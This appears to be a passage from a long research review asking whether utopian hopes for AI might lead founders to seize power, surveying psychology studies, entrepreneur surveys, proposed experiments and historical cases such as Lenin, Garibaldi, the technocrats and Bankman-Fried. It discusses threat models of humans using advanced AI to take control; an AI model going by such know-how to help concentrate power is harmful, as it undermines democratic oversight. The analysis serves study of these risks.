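| Wanting to protect the environment for future people | 0.14 | −0.21 |

The result on charity is the most useful for judging motives. People who accepted harm were not more generous, even though the imaginary employer promised to double whatever they gave to people in poor countries. They should have been more generous if they accepted harm out of concern for the greater good. Some people who say that the end justifies the means may therefore not care much about the end, as the rationalization hypothesis would predict. However, the bonus was hypothetical, and a correlation of 0.30 with psychopathic traits is low enough that many people who accept harm are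 not callous.

The last row is the closest the study comes to measuring longtermism. People who wanted to protect the environment for future generations were slightly less willing to harm innocent people. But this was only one question about the environment, and wanting to leave the next generations a decent planet is very different from wanting to fill the galaxy with minds.

Moral philosophers gave a very different result. Kahane and colleagues recruited 81 of them, more than half of them graduate students, through mailing lists including those of the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran. The correlation between the two attitudes in this group was 0.75, so about 77% of those in the upper half on one would be in the upper half on the other. This supports Torres's worry better than anything in the public samples, because it suggests that people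 who adopt impartial concern as an explicit theory also tend to accept the harm.

The correlation is probably larger than it would be among philosophers in general, because the researchers deliberately chose some groups that lean towards utilitarianism and others that oppose it, such as a conservative bioethics centre. Sampling from opposite ends of a range tends to strengthen a correlation. Kahane and colleagues also compared their philosophers by moral theory, not by institution, so the result does not show how effective altruists differ from other utilitarians. And if professional ethicists mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom, as the studies Brennan cites suggest, a philosopher who accepts torture on a questionnaire may be no more dangerous than anyone else.

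### Who approves of uploading a mind

AI safety researchers have worried that a callous person might try to be the first to upload their mind to a computer, and use the resulting abilities to dominate everyone else. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) looked for a link between such personalities and approval of mind uploading. The 1,007 participants, all native English speakers recruited online, completed personality questionnaires and judged 12 dilemmas about harming one person, usually to save several. They then read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his brain cells one at a time and copy them to a computer, his body falls to the floor, and he wakes up inside the machine.

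Participants who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others in a calculating way, were slightly more approving of what the scientist did. The correlation was 0.18, so most of the variation in approval has some other explanation. By the same bell-curve estimate as before, about 56% of the more Machiavellian half of the sample would be in the more approving half.

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a prediction about psychopathy, not Machiavellianism. The link with psychopathy was weak and disappeared when they adjusted their statistical model. The model fitted better when they replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism. They suggest that psychopaths are too impulsive to care about a technology that might bring power in the distant future, whereas Machiavellians plan ahead. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results,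 so it needs testing on new people.

A larger problem is that participants judged somebody else's decision. They were not asked whether they wanted to be uploaded themselves, or what they would do with the power. They were asked whether the scientist had acted morally and whether he deserved punishment, and a manipulative person may be slower to condemn unusual behaviour. Approval correlated most strongly with how easily sexual matters disgusted people (−0.32), which suggests the questions partly measured squeamishness. A squeamish person might want to control AI as much as anyone. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that the risk of selfish people exploiting AGI may be "non-trivial". That may well be true, but a small difference in how people judge a fictional scientist is weak evidence for it.

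A second paper, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), examined the same participants' beliefs about death. Approval of the scientist averaged 4.58 out of 7 among people who believed death was the end, 4.21 among the uncertain, and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had linked approval to fear of death. These results fit the self-interested motive of wanting to live forever, since a person who expects no afterlife has more to gain from living on through technology.

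The paper also gives a little evidence against the idea that these hopes appeal mainly to people with an inflated sense of their own importance. Participants who felt that their lives mattered even in so large a universe approved of uploading less (a correlation of −0.19), although people can feel this strongly without being grandiose. In the 2021 paper, narcissism was unrelated to approval.

### What imagining a utopia does

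These surveys cannot show whether a vision changes what people do, because respondents already held their beliefs when they were surveyed. Experiments can, by randomly assigning some people to think about a vision. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando et al., 2018) found that people who thought about an ideal society became more critical of their own society and more willing to change it. The effect seemed to depend on first imagining the ideal and then comparing it with the present, as Yudkowsky did when he contrasted a posthuman future with the world's daily deaths.

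The researchers measured willingness to change society by asking about actions such as talking to friends and family, giving money to an organization and volunteering. Most citizens would welcome more of all three. A vision that makes people volunteer might also make a powerful person want to take charge, but the study could not test this because its participants had no opportunity to do so.

Different utopias also have different effects. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues described an ideal green city to some participants, an ideal science-fiction city to others, and neither to a control group. The green city had clean energy, protected wildlife and just enough for everyone to share. The science-fiction city had immense sources of energy, advanced technology and material abundance, much like the future many AI executives promise. People who liked the green city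 tended to become more willing to work for social change. The science-fiction city was associated with low motivation, even among people who liked it.

A conference summary by Fernando in *Project Earthrise* describes the second result as the absence of an effect, so the high-tech vision probably failed to motivate people rather than making them more passive. The first experiment had only 124 participants in three groups, so it could reliably detect only medium or larger effects.

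Fernando and colleagues trace the difference partly to whether people thought ordinary citizens could help. Most people expect technology to advance whatever they do, and few can contribute to it. But the head of an AI company controls thousands of engineers and billions of dollars of computing power, and can reasonably believe that the science-fiction future depends partly on his decisions. If a sense of being able to help makes people more likely to act on a vision, this one could strongly motivate the few people building the technology even though it doesn't motivate the public. The experiment is therefore no reason to worry less about them, although it does suggest that publicity about AI-made abundance will not recruit many activists.

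People already committed to a cause may respond differently again. *What could be?*, a study of the kinds of utopia people imagine, describes an experiment by Bird and colleagues in which utopian thinking left supporters of climate justice less exhausted but did not change how much collective action they took. A utopian vision may likewise help a founder persist through years of setbacks more than it motivates him to start.

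### What technology entrepreneurs want

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed people much closer to AI companies. In February 2017 they wrote to 4,245 founders and chief executives chosen at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 replies, a response rate of 16%, and analysed the 603 from American citizens and residents. For comparison they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

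Only 23.5% of the entrepreneurs wanted a government that provides nothing except defence and police, compared with 43.8% of Democrats in the general public, although popular accounts describe the entrepreneurs as libertarians. Large majorities supported higher taxes on the rich (83% for people making over $1 million a year) and universal healthcare (82%). They also scored very low on authoritarianism. But the survey measured that trait with questions about which qualities people value in children, such as curiosity or good manners, and obedience or self-reliance, so a low score does not rule out wanting to make every important decision at work.

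The entrepreneurs resembled Republican donors on regulation. Most thought it was too hard to fire workers (82%), and most wanted labour unions to have less influence (74%). Asked to choose between four combinations of policies, 60.1% picked light regulation together with taxes on the wealthy to pay for social programmes. Democrats in the general public were the next most likely group to pick this combination, at 36.3%.

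So these entrepreneurs were more willing to share their money than their authority, much like Anthropic's founders, who have pledged most of their wealth to charity but will keep their votes. This preference seems common among technology founders, whatever they think about humanity's future. But founders can oppose the power of governments and unions over their companies without wanting power over everyone else.

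The study also contains a good test for rationalization. Broockman and colleagues asked some participants whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand is high, and others whether it was fair for florists to raise their prices on holidays. Among the entrepreneurs, 93% defended Uber and 96% defended the florists. Most Democrats and Republicans in the general public thought the florists were being unfair. Entrepreneurs who were only making excuses for their own industry should have been harder on the florists, so they apparently believed in the principle. Broockman and colleagues also found that computer science students at Stanford, who had no companies to protect yet, opposed regulation less strongly than the entrepreneurs but more strongly than biology students.

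The entrepreneurs in this survey had far less power than the people who now run leading AI companies. Their companies had typically raised well over $1 million, but not billions. Founders whose companies had failed were less likely to answer. The survey took place more than five years before ChatGPT was released, and some of these founders may have changed their politics since. The questions covered drones and self-driving cars, but not AGI or posthuman life.

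### From these samples to a founder

Participants in these studies differ from AI founders in ways that could change the results. Someone who has raised billions of dollars to build AGI has shown unusual ambition, while an ordinary person who approves of mind uploading may have none. A belief that has no effect on someone without ambition could still influence what an ambitious person tries to achieve.

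Selection could also hide a real effect. Suppose people start AI companies either because they have a great vision or because they love being in charge. Nearly all founders without the vision would then love being in charge. A survey of founders might therefore find that believers wanted control no more than the others did, even if the believers sought it only because of their vision.

Most of the evidence is also correlational, so a desire for power could lead people to these views rather than result from them. A person who enjoys power may like to believe that humanity's future depends on a few exceptional people. Machiavellians may approve of uploading because they hope to use it, or something else, such as a low regard for convention, may explain both the trait and the approval. Only the experiments on utopias can separate cause from effect, but their participants read about an imaginary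 city, which is very different from believing in a future for 20 years.

Averages matter less here than in most research, since it takes only one person to attempt a coup, and a low average among AI executives would not rule out such a person. In the two public samples that took the Oxford scale, between 5% and 9% of people scored 5 or more out of 7 on instrumental harm. A group of 20 executives with the same range of views as these samples would probably include at least one person who scored that high. Most people with such scores would never try to seize power.

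Surveys of effective altruists, longtermists and AI researchers can avoid some of these problems if they ask the right questions. Asking whether it is ever right to break a rule for a good end would be nearly useless. Kahane and colleagues dropped statements about lying and breaking promises from their scale partly because few people think either is always wrong. Asking whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity would show how common successionism is, which the impressions of insiders such as Lanier cannot. But a successionist might not mind who builds the successors, so surveys would also need to ask who should control AGI, and whether respondents would answer differently if they were offered control themselves.

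### How to measure willingness to seize AI

An experiment could build on the comparison of Uber with the florists. Researchers could describe an AI company about to build the first superintelligence to senior staff at AI companies and to people of similar rank in another industry, such as pharmaceuticals. They could randomly vary who would have sole control of the superintelligence (the participant, an equally careful colleague, or a group of governments), what that control required (from winning a shareholder vote to deceiving a government), and whether superintelligence would lead to people settling the galaxy or only to large profits.

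As an invented example, suppose that 40% of participants accepted sole control for themselves and 38% accepted it for the equally careful colleague. Participants would seem to care about whether the person in control is careful, not about being in charge themselves. If only 10% accepted it for the colleague, most of the 40% would want control for some reason other than safety. The researchers could then check whether the promise of a settled galaxy raised both figures, which would mean it made people favour concentrated control in general, or only the first, which would mean it gave them a reason to prefer themselves.

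Few people would admit to a stranger that they might deceive a government, so survey researchers can use a method called a list experiment. They give half the participants four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus the sensitive one. They ask each person only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal their answer to the sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, about 20% agree with the sensitive statement.

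This method, however, needs many participants. With 120 in each half, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points, so the true figure could be anything from zero to 45%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take more than 6,000 participants. There are enough AI researchers for that, but far too few people in charge of leading AI companies. Even a study of correlations would need about 240 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting one as small as that between Machiavellianism and approval of uploading.

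A better plan might be to survey students and junior researchers before any of them has power, and follow them for decades. The study could show whether those with the grandest hopes for AI were more likely to seek control of it, and whether they gave it up when they had promised to. Repeating the questions after each promotion would also address the concern of Davidson and colleagues that people's ambitions grow with their opportunities. But AI is advancing so quickly that somebody may gain control of it long before the study is finished.

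## Earlier attempts to gain power for the sake of a better world

People tried to gain power for the sake of a better world long before anyone hoped to build AGI, and some of them reasoned much as today's utopians and transhumanists do. Historians know the outcomes of many of these attempts, including whether the victors gave the power back.

### The case against blueprints

In *Utopia and Violence*, a June 1947 address in Brussels, the philosopher Karl Popper set out the classic argument that utopian plans end in tyranny. Utopians, he argued, think political action is rational only if it serves a final goal, so they start with a blueprint of the ideal society. Science cannot settle which ideal is best, so people with different ideals disagree as religions do, and a utopian who cannot persuade the others has to defeat them. Building the ideal society also takes a long time, during which people's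 wishes change. If the goal changed too, the earlier sacrifices would be wasted, so the planners suppress criticism to keep the goal fixed.

Popper was open to ambitious reform. He wanted a guaranteed minimum income and saw no reason why an international court and police force should fail. His rule was to fight concrete evils rather than pursue abstract goods, because people who disagree about what an ideal society looks like can usually agree that hunger is bad. He also opposed making one generation suffer for the sake of later ones, even with "a large number of generations profiting by it". This contradicts Bostrom's calculation, in which the number of future lives matters most. A longtermist could reply that extinction would be a concrete evil for people alive now, so preventing it satisfies Popper's rule.

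In his 1988 lecture *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Isaiah Berlin argued that a perfect society is impossible even in theory, because good things such as liberty and equality conflict. He warned that people who believe in a final solution to society's problems will think no sacrifice too great, because they expect the result to be perfect and last forever. Berlin observed that people certainly die for this ideal, but it is never achieved.

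Curing cancer is a fine aim by Popper's rule, but building a posthuman civilization among the stars is a dangerous one. His argument fits AI imperfectly because it depends on the plan taking a long time and needing many people's cooperation. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years has less need to keep a whole society loyal to the goal, since machines could do most of the work. That removes one reason for repression along the way, but it also makes it easier to impose the result on people who never agreed to it.

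### Visions without conquest

Many reformers with sweeping visions never seized power. British abolitionists organized petitions, boycotted sugar grown by slaves and persuaded Parliament to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Parliament compensated the slave owners with £20 million. Popper could answer that slavery was a concrete evil, so abolition was the kind of reform he recommended.

The industrialist Robert Owen tested his plan for a better society on volunteers. He believed that cooperative villages would make people both happy and good, and in 1825 he bought the town of New Harmony, Indiana, to prove it. The residents quarrelled and gave up the experiment after about two years. Since they could leave, Owen's mistake did them little harm. Believers in superintelligence cannot easily test their vision this way, because a machine that remade the economy would affect people who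 had never volunteered.

American abolitionists disagreed about whether to use violence. William Lloyd Garrison rejected it for most of his career, while John Brown seized a federal armoury in 1859, hoping to start a slave uprising. Both men thought slavery was an absolute evil that had to end at once, so this belief alone cannot explain why only Brown took up arms.

### What the worst atrocities have in common

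*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a study posted in February 2026, proposes three traits that make a belief dangerous. Fanatics are certain they possess the truth, divide humanity into good people and irredeemably evil ones, and will use any means, including mass violence. The researchers think the worst cases require all three, since a Nazi who weighed evidence might change his mind, and someone who hates but is unwilling to act on it does little damage. They contrast fanatics with Martin Luther King, who had radical aims and strong convictions but stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence.

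The researchers compiled a list of 116 mass killings since 1800, each with more than 100,000 deaths. Together they killed 266 million people, 181 million of them in the ten deadliest. The researchers judged fanaticism to be a major driver of eight of those ten, including the Holocaust, Stalin's terror and the Taiping Rebellion, a holy war in nineteenth-century China. Of the other two, they attributed King Leopold's rule in the Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to rivalry between great powers.

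The researchers admit that they "aren't historians" and are unsure about many of their classifications. The death tolls are also rough. Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) puts deaths from mass killings since the start of the twentieth century at between 80 million and 200 million. The count of eight depends partly on the researchers' decision to split the Second World War into three entries, and treating it as one would remove two of the eight. Adjusting for world population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and lower the count to seven. The researchers are still confident that fanaticism contributed to most deaths from mass violence since 1800, which is hard to dispute given what Hitler, Stalin and Mao did.

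Their decision to leave out unintended deaths matters more for judging utopias. It excludes the roughly 30 million people who starved in Mao's Great Leap Forward, because the researchers think they died from his delusions about farming and not because he wanted them dead. Yet this famine may be the best example of what Popper feared from planners whom nobody can contradict. An AI founder with too much power seems far more likely to cause this kind of disaster, by being wrong when nobody can stop him, than to set out to exterminate anyone.

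The study's idea of fanaticism is also rather loose. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist pointed out that confident, supposedly rational worldviews can also lead to mass killing. The United States encouraged the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people, while presenting liberal democracy as a universal good. One of the researchers replied that fanatical anti-communism was largely responsible. That may be true, but if supporters of a moderate ideology count as fanatics whenever they back a massacre, the link between fanaticism and massacres is partly true by definition.

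Specialists disagree about how much ideology matters in mass killing. DIIS's *Ideology and mass killing*, a Danish research institute's introduction to Leader Maynard's book, describes one camp that blames extremist goals and hatreds, and another that finds few committed believers among the killers and blames self-interest or social pressure. Leader Maynard disagrees with both. According to Peak's (2023) review of the book, also titled *Ideology and mass killing*, he shows that the hard-line security politics behind mass killing can take hold without any especially extreme or hateful ideology. If he is right, fear may be a better warning sign than utopian hope. AI's leaders express plenty of fear, too. OpenAI's founders feared a DeepMind dictatorship, and Amodei wants democracies to have military superiority because he fears autocrats.

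### Whether the goal or the traits do the work

A reader of the fanaticism study thought its researchers were wrong about the cause of atrocities. The reader argued that atrocities become possible when one side grows much stronger than the other, and that ideology has so little influence that just as many people would be harmed without it. The Mongols, for example, built their empire without considering their enemies evil. A researcher replied that some crimes, such as the Holocaust and Stalin's Great Purge, would plausibly not have happened without fanatical beliefs. These positions are compatible, because people can conquer without a utopian ideology, but an ideology can still determine what they do after they win.

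Owen had a utopian goal without the three traits and hurt hardly anyone, which suggests that the traits cause most of the harm. Such a goal still makes it easier to accept any means, because a person who expects victory to redeem the world can excuse almost anything that brings it closer. But it does not produce the hatred and does not necessarily produce the certainty.

The evidence that believers in AI have these traits is patchy. Andreessen comes closest, with a manifesto in which he admits no concerns about technology and lists enemies. Yudkowsky, by contrast, changed his mind about whether to hurry, and Amodei doubts that democracy will win. Most leaders describe their rivals as reckless, not evil. Some theorists have discussed drastic acts such as destroying other people's AI hardware, but arguing for such acts in public is very different from secretly preparing them. Nobody who runs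 a leading AI company has shown all three traits in public.

The fanaticism study is more concerned with temperament. It notes that the heads of some leading AI companies have shown "erratic judgment or questionable character". Its researchers suspect that fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup, but they worry most about how such people would rule afterwards. The researchers are longtermists, like several other opponents of seizing control, and a footnote adds that effective altruism, a movement closely tied to longtermism, might "run the risk of becoming fanatical itself".

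A list of atrocities cannot show how dangerous utopian beliefs usually are, because it leaves out every movement that killed nobody. If, hypothetically, 500 utopian movements had existed since 1800 and eight of them had each caused one of the ten worst atrocities, utopians would be behind 80% of those atrocities, even though fewer than 2% of utopian movements had caused one. The study's own estimates suggest a similar gap. It estimates that between 500 million and a billion people alive today may be fanatics, but counts only three authoritarian states that a fanatical ideology clearly governs: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan.

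Hindsight adds another bias, since a movement that killed millions looks more fanatical than one that dissolved after a few meetings. The researchers partly address this by quoting what Hitler and Lenin wrote years before they took power. In a fairer test, readers who did not know the outcomes would rate the founding documents of many movements for the three traits, and the researchers would then check which movements turned violent.

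### Who gave the power back

Giuseppe Garibaldi wanted a united Italy, and in May 1860 he invaded Sicily with about a thousand volunteers and declared himself dictator. By September he had taken Naples. After the southern Italians voted to join the new kingdom, he asked King Victor Emmanuel to let him govern the south for another year. The king refused, and Garibaldi handed over his conquests and went home to his island farm. He evidently enjoyed command, but he gave it up when someone else could achieve what he wanted, as a person really motivated by a vision would.

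Lenin also described his rule as temporary, writing in 1917 that the state would begin to wither away after the revolution. His party won only about a quarter of the vote for the assembly that was to write Russia's constitution, and in January 1918 he dissolved the assembly after one sitting. Lenin may have been sincere. He had held his beliefs for decades, through exile and poverty, and could tell himself that the voters did not yet understand their interests. But nobody outside his party had the right to decide when his rule should end.

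The fanaticism study notes that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and that it took foreign armies to remove the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Leaders who promise to give up power later, and who decide for themselves when to do so, therefore have a poor record of keeping that promise. Given this record, Brockman and Sutskever's demand for an ironclad agreement in 2017 looks sensible, whatever Musk's motives were. Garibaldi kept his word without such an agreement, but he faced a king with a larger army.

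### The technocrats

The technocracy movement of the 1930s made promises closer to those of today's AI companies. Its leader, Howard Scott, believed that machines could already produce plenty for everyone in North America, and that money and politicians stood in the way. His organization wanted to replace money with energy certificates, give everyone an equal share and cut the working week to about 16 hours. In an essay for The New York Times (2025), the historian Jill Lepore writes that leading technocrats wanted scientists and engineers to replace elected officials, civil servants and the rest of government.

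The Kirkus review of Lepore's 2026 book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, calls technocracy a variety of fascism. The technocrats rejected democracy but did not try to overthrow it. They ran no candidates and had no fighting force. They expected the economy to collapse and a desperate public to turn to the engineers. Instead the public elected Franklin Roosevelt and lost interest in technocracy, especially once reporters found that Scott had exaggerated his career as an engineer. The hope of abundance had led the technocrats to claim total authority for people like themselves, but the claim did little harm because everyone else was free to ignore it.

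Lepore connects the movement to Musk through his grandfather Joshua Haldeman, one of its leaders in Canada. She finds that many of Musk's ideas about government and economics resemble Haldeman's. But Haldeman died when Musk was two, and descent from a technocrat is no better a guide to motive than descent from eugenics. The technocrats also wanted to abolish private profit, which Musk shows no sign of wanting.

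In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, an interview by Chris Hedges (2026), Lepore said that government by machine came about largely by accident over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. But she thinks a few technology leaders, men at the head of huge corporations, now "quite purposefully" want to replace liberal democracies with their own rule. Szalai (2026), in *Rule by automation*, a review of Lepore's book, reports her view that the dynamics behind this are extremely old.

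In the interview, Lepore draws on public writings and remarks by Musk, Thiel, Andreessen and Altman, including their fond memories of the science fiction they read as boys. She finds their use of it odd because H. G. Wells, for example, was a socialist who opposed empires. This weakens the case that the books gave them their ambitions, since a reader who wants to rule after reading Wells probably wanted to rule already. Some of these men may only expect democracy to matter less, so their public statements about a machine-run future do not prove that they intend to abolish it.

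### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is the closest case because he belonged to the effective altruism movement and invested in an AI company. As a student, he planned to work for animal welfare. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, suggested that he could do more good by earning a lot of money and giving it away. Bankman-Fried took a job at a trading firm and donated about half his salary.

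Most people value their second million dollars less than their first, so they are wise not to gamble the first to get the second. Bankman-Fried argued that this hardly applies to a donor, because the world's problems can absorb billions. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it, and whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the second Earth was as valuable as the first.

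Each round of that game multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so after ten rounds the expected number is about 1.22. But the chance that anything is left is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about one in 840. Someone who cares only about the expected number will keep playing until ruin is almost certain. Playing even one round would violate Bostrom's maxim of minimizing existential risk, so accepting the game was not standard longtermism.

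FTX had secretly let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, spend FTX customers' deposits. When customers tried to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried had talked in private about accepting a similar bet with the world at stake, and that he thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit with his utilitarianism. She had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, but her account of his attitude to risk matches what he had told Cowen in public. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, though he maintains that he never meant to steal.

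Before FTX collapsed, Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million in Anthropic for a stake of about 8%. FTX's bankruptcy managers later sold the stake for roughly $1.3 billion. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has said he saw enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and sell him only nonvoting shares. The investment therefore gave Bankman-Fried no control over AI, and it does not show whether he wanted any. He could have invested to support safer AI, to get richer, or both.

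People still disagree about whether effective altruism was Sam Bankman-Fried's motive or his cover. Those who think it was a cover rely heavily on messages he sent to the journalist Kelsey Piper days after FTX collapsed, in which he agreed that his talk of ethics had been largely a front. He later said he had meant the things companies do to look respectable. He also lived in a Bahamian penthouse that cost more than $30 million and spent lavishly on celebrities and politicians. The judge concluded that he had wanted great political influence, which someone who planned to save the world through politics would also want.

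Several facts suggest that altruism was a real motive. He gave money away before he was famous, and he described the same reasoning in private as in public. Altruism, unlike greed, also explains why he kept taking enormous risks when he was already a billionaire. A second billion does little for a selfish person, but someone who thinks it will save as many lives as the first would see stopping as a failure of duty.

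Bankman-Fried might well have committed fraud without effective altruism. Do Kwon and Alex Mashinsky, who ran other cryptocurrency businesses that failed in 2022, pleaded guilty to fraud, and neither was known for a similar philosophy. Thousands of effective altruists, meanwhile, earned money to give away and stole nothing. The most likely influence of Bankman-Fried's beliefs was on how much he was willing to risk and how easily he could excuse it, though he may also have been a natural gambler who chose a version of altruism that supported gambling. His answer to Cowen is worrying for the same reason, since he was willing to risk everyone's lives on his own calculations and did not suggest asking them.

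### Where AI companies differ

These cases show that a sincere hope for humanity can lead a person to claim power over others, and that sincerity does not make the person careful or willing to give up that power. They do not show how likely an AI founder is to do the same, because there are too few of them and historians remember the disasters better than the attempts that never gained power.

AI companies also work under constraints that Lenin did not face. They have competitors, their executives are subject to court orders, and customers can stop buying their products. Their employees joined to write software, not to fight for a cause, and can resign. Hitler and Mao needed huge numbers of followers who were ready to kill, and recruited them partly with creeds that promised paradise and named an enemy. If a chief executive tried to recruit engineers for a coup, someone would probably tell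 the press within a day.

Every past ruler depended on soldiers and officials. If Davidson and colleagues are right that advanced AI could replace them, a founder would need neither a mass movement nor a creed to inspire one. The absence of a fanatical mass following around today's AI companies is therefore less reassuring than it would have been in 1917.
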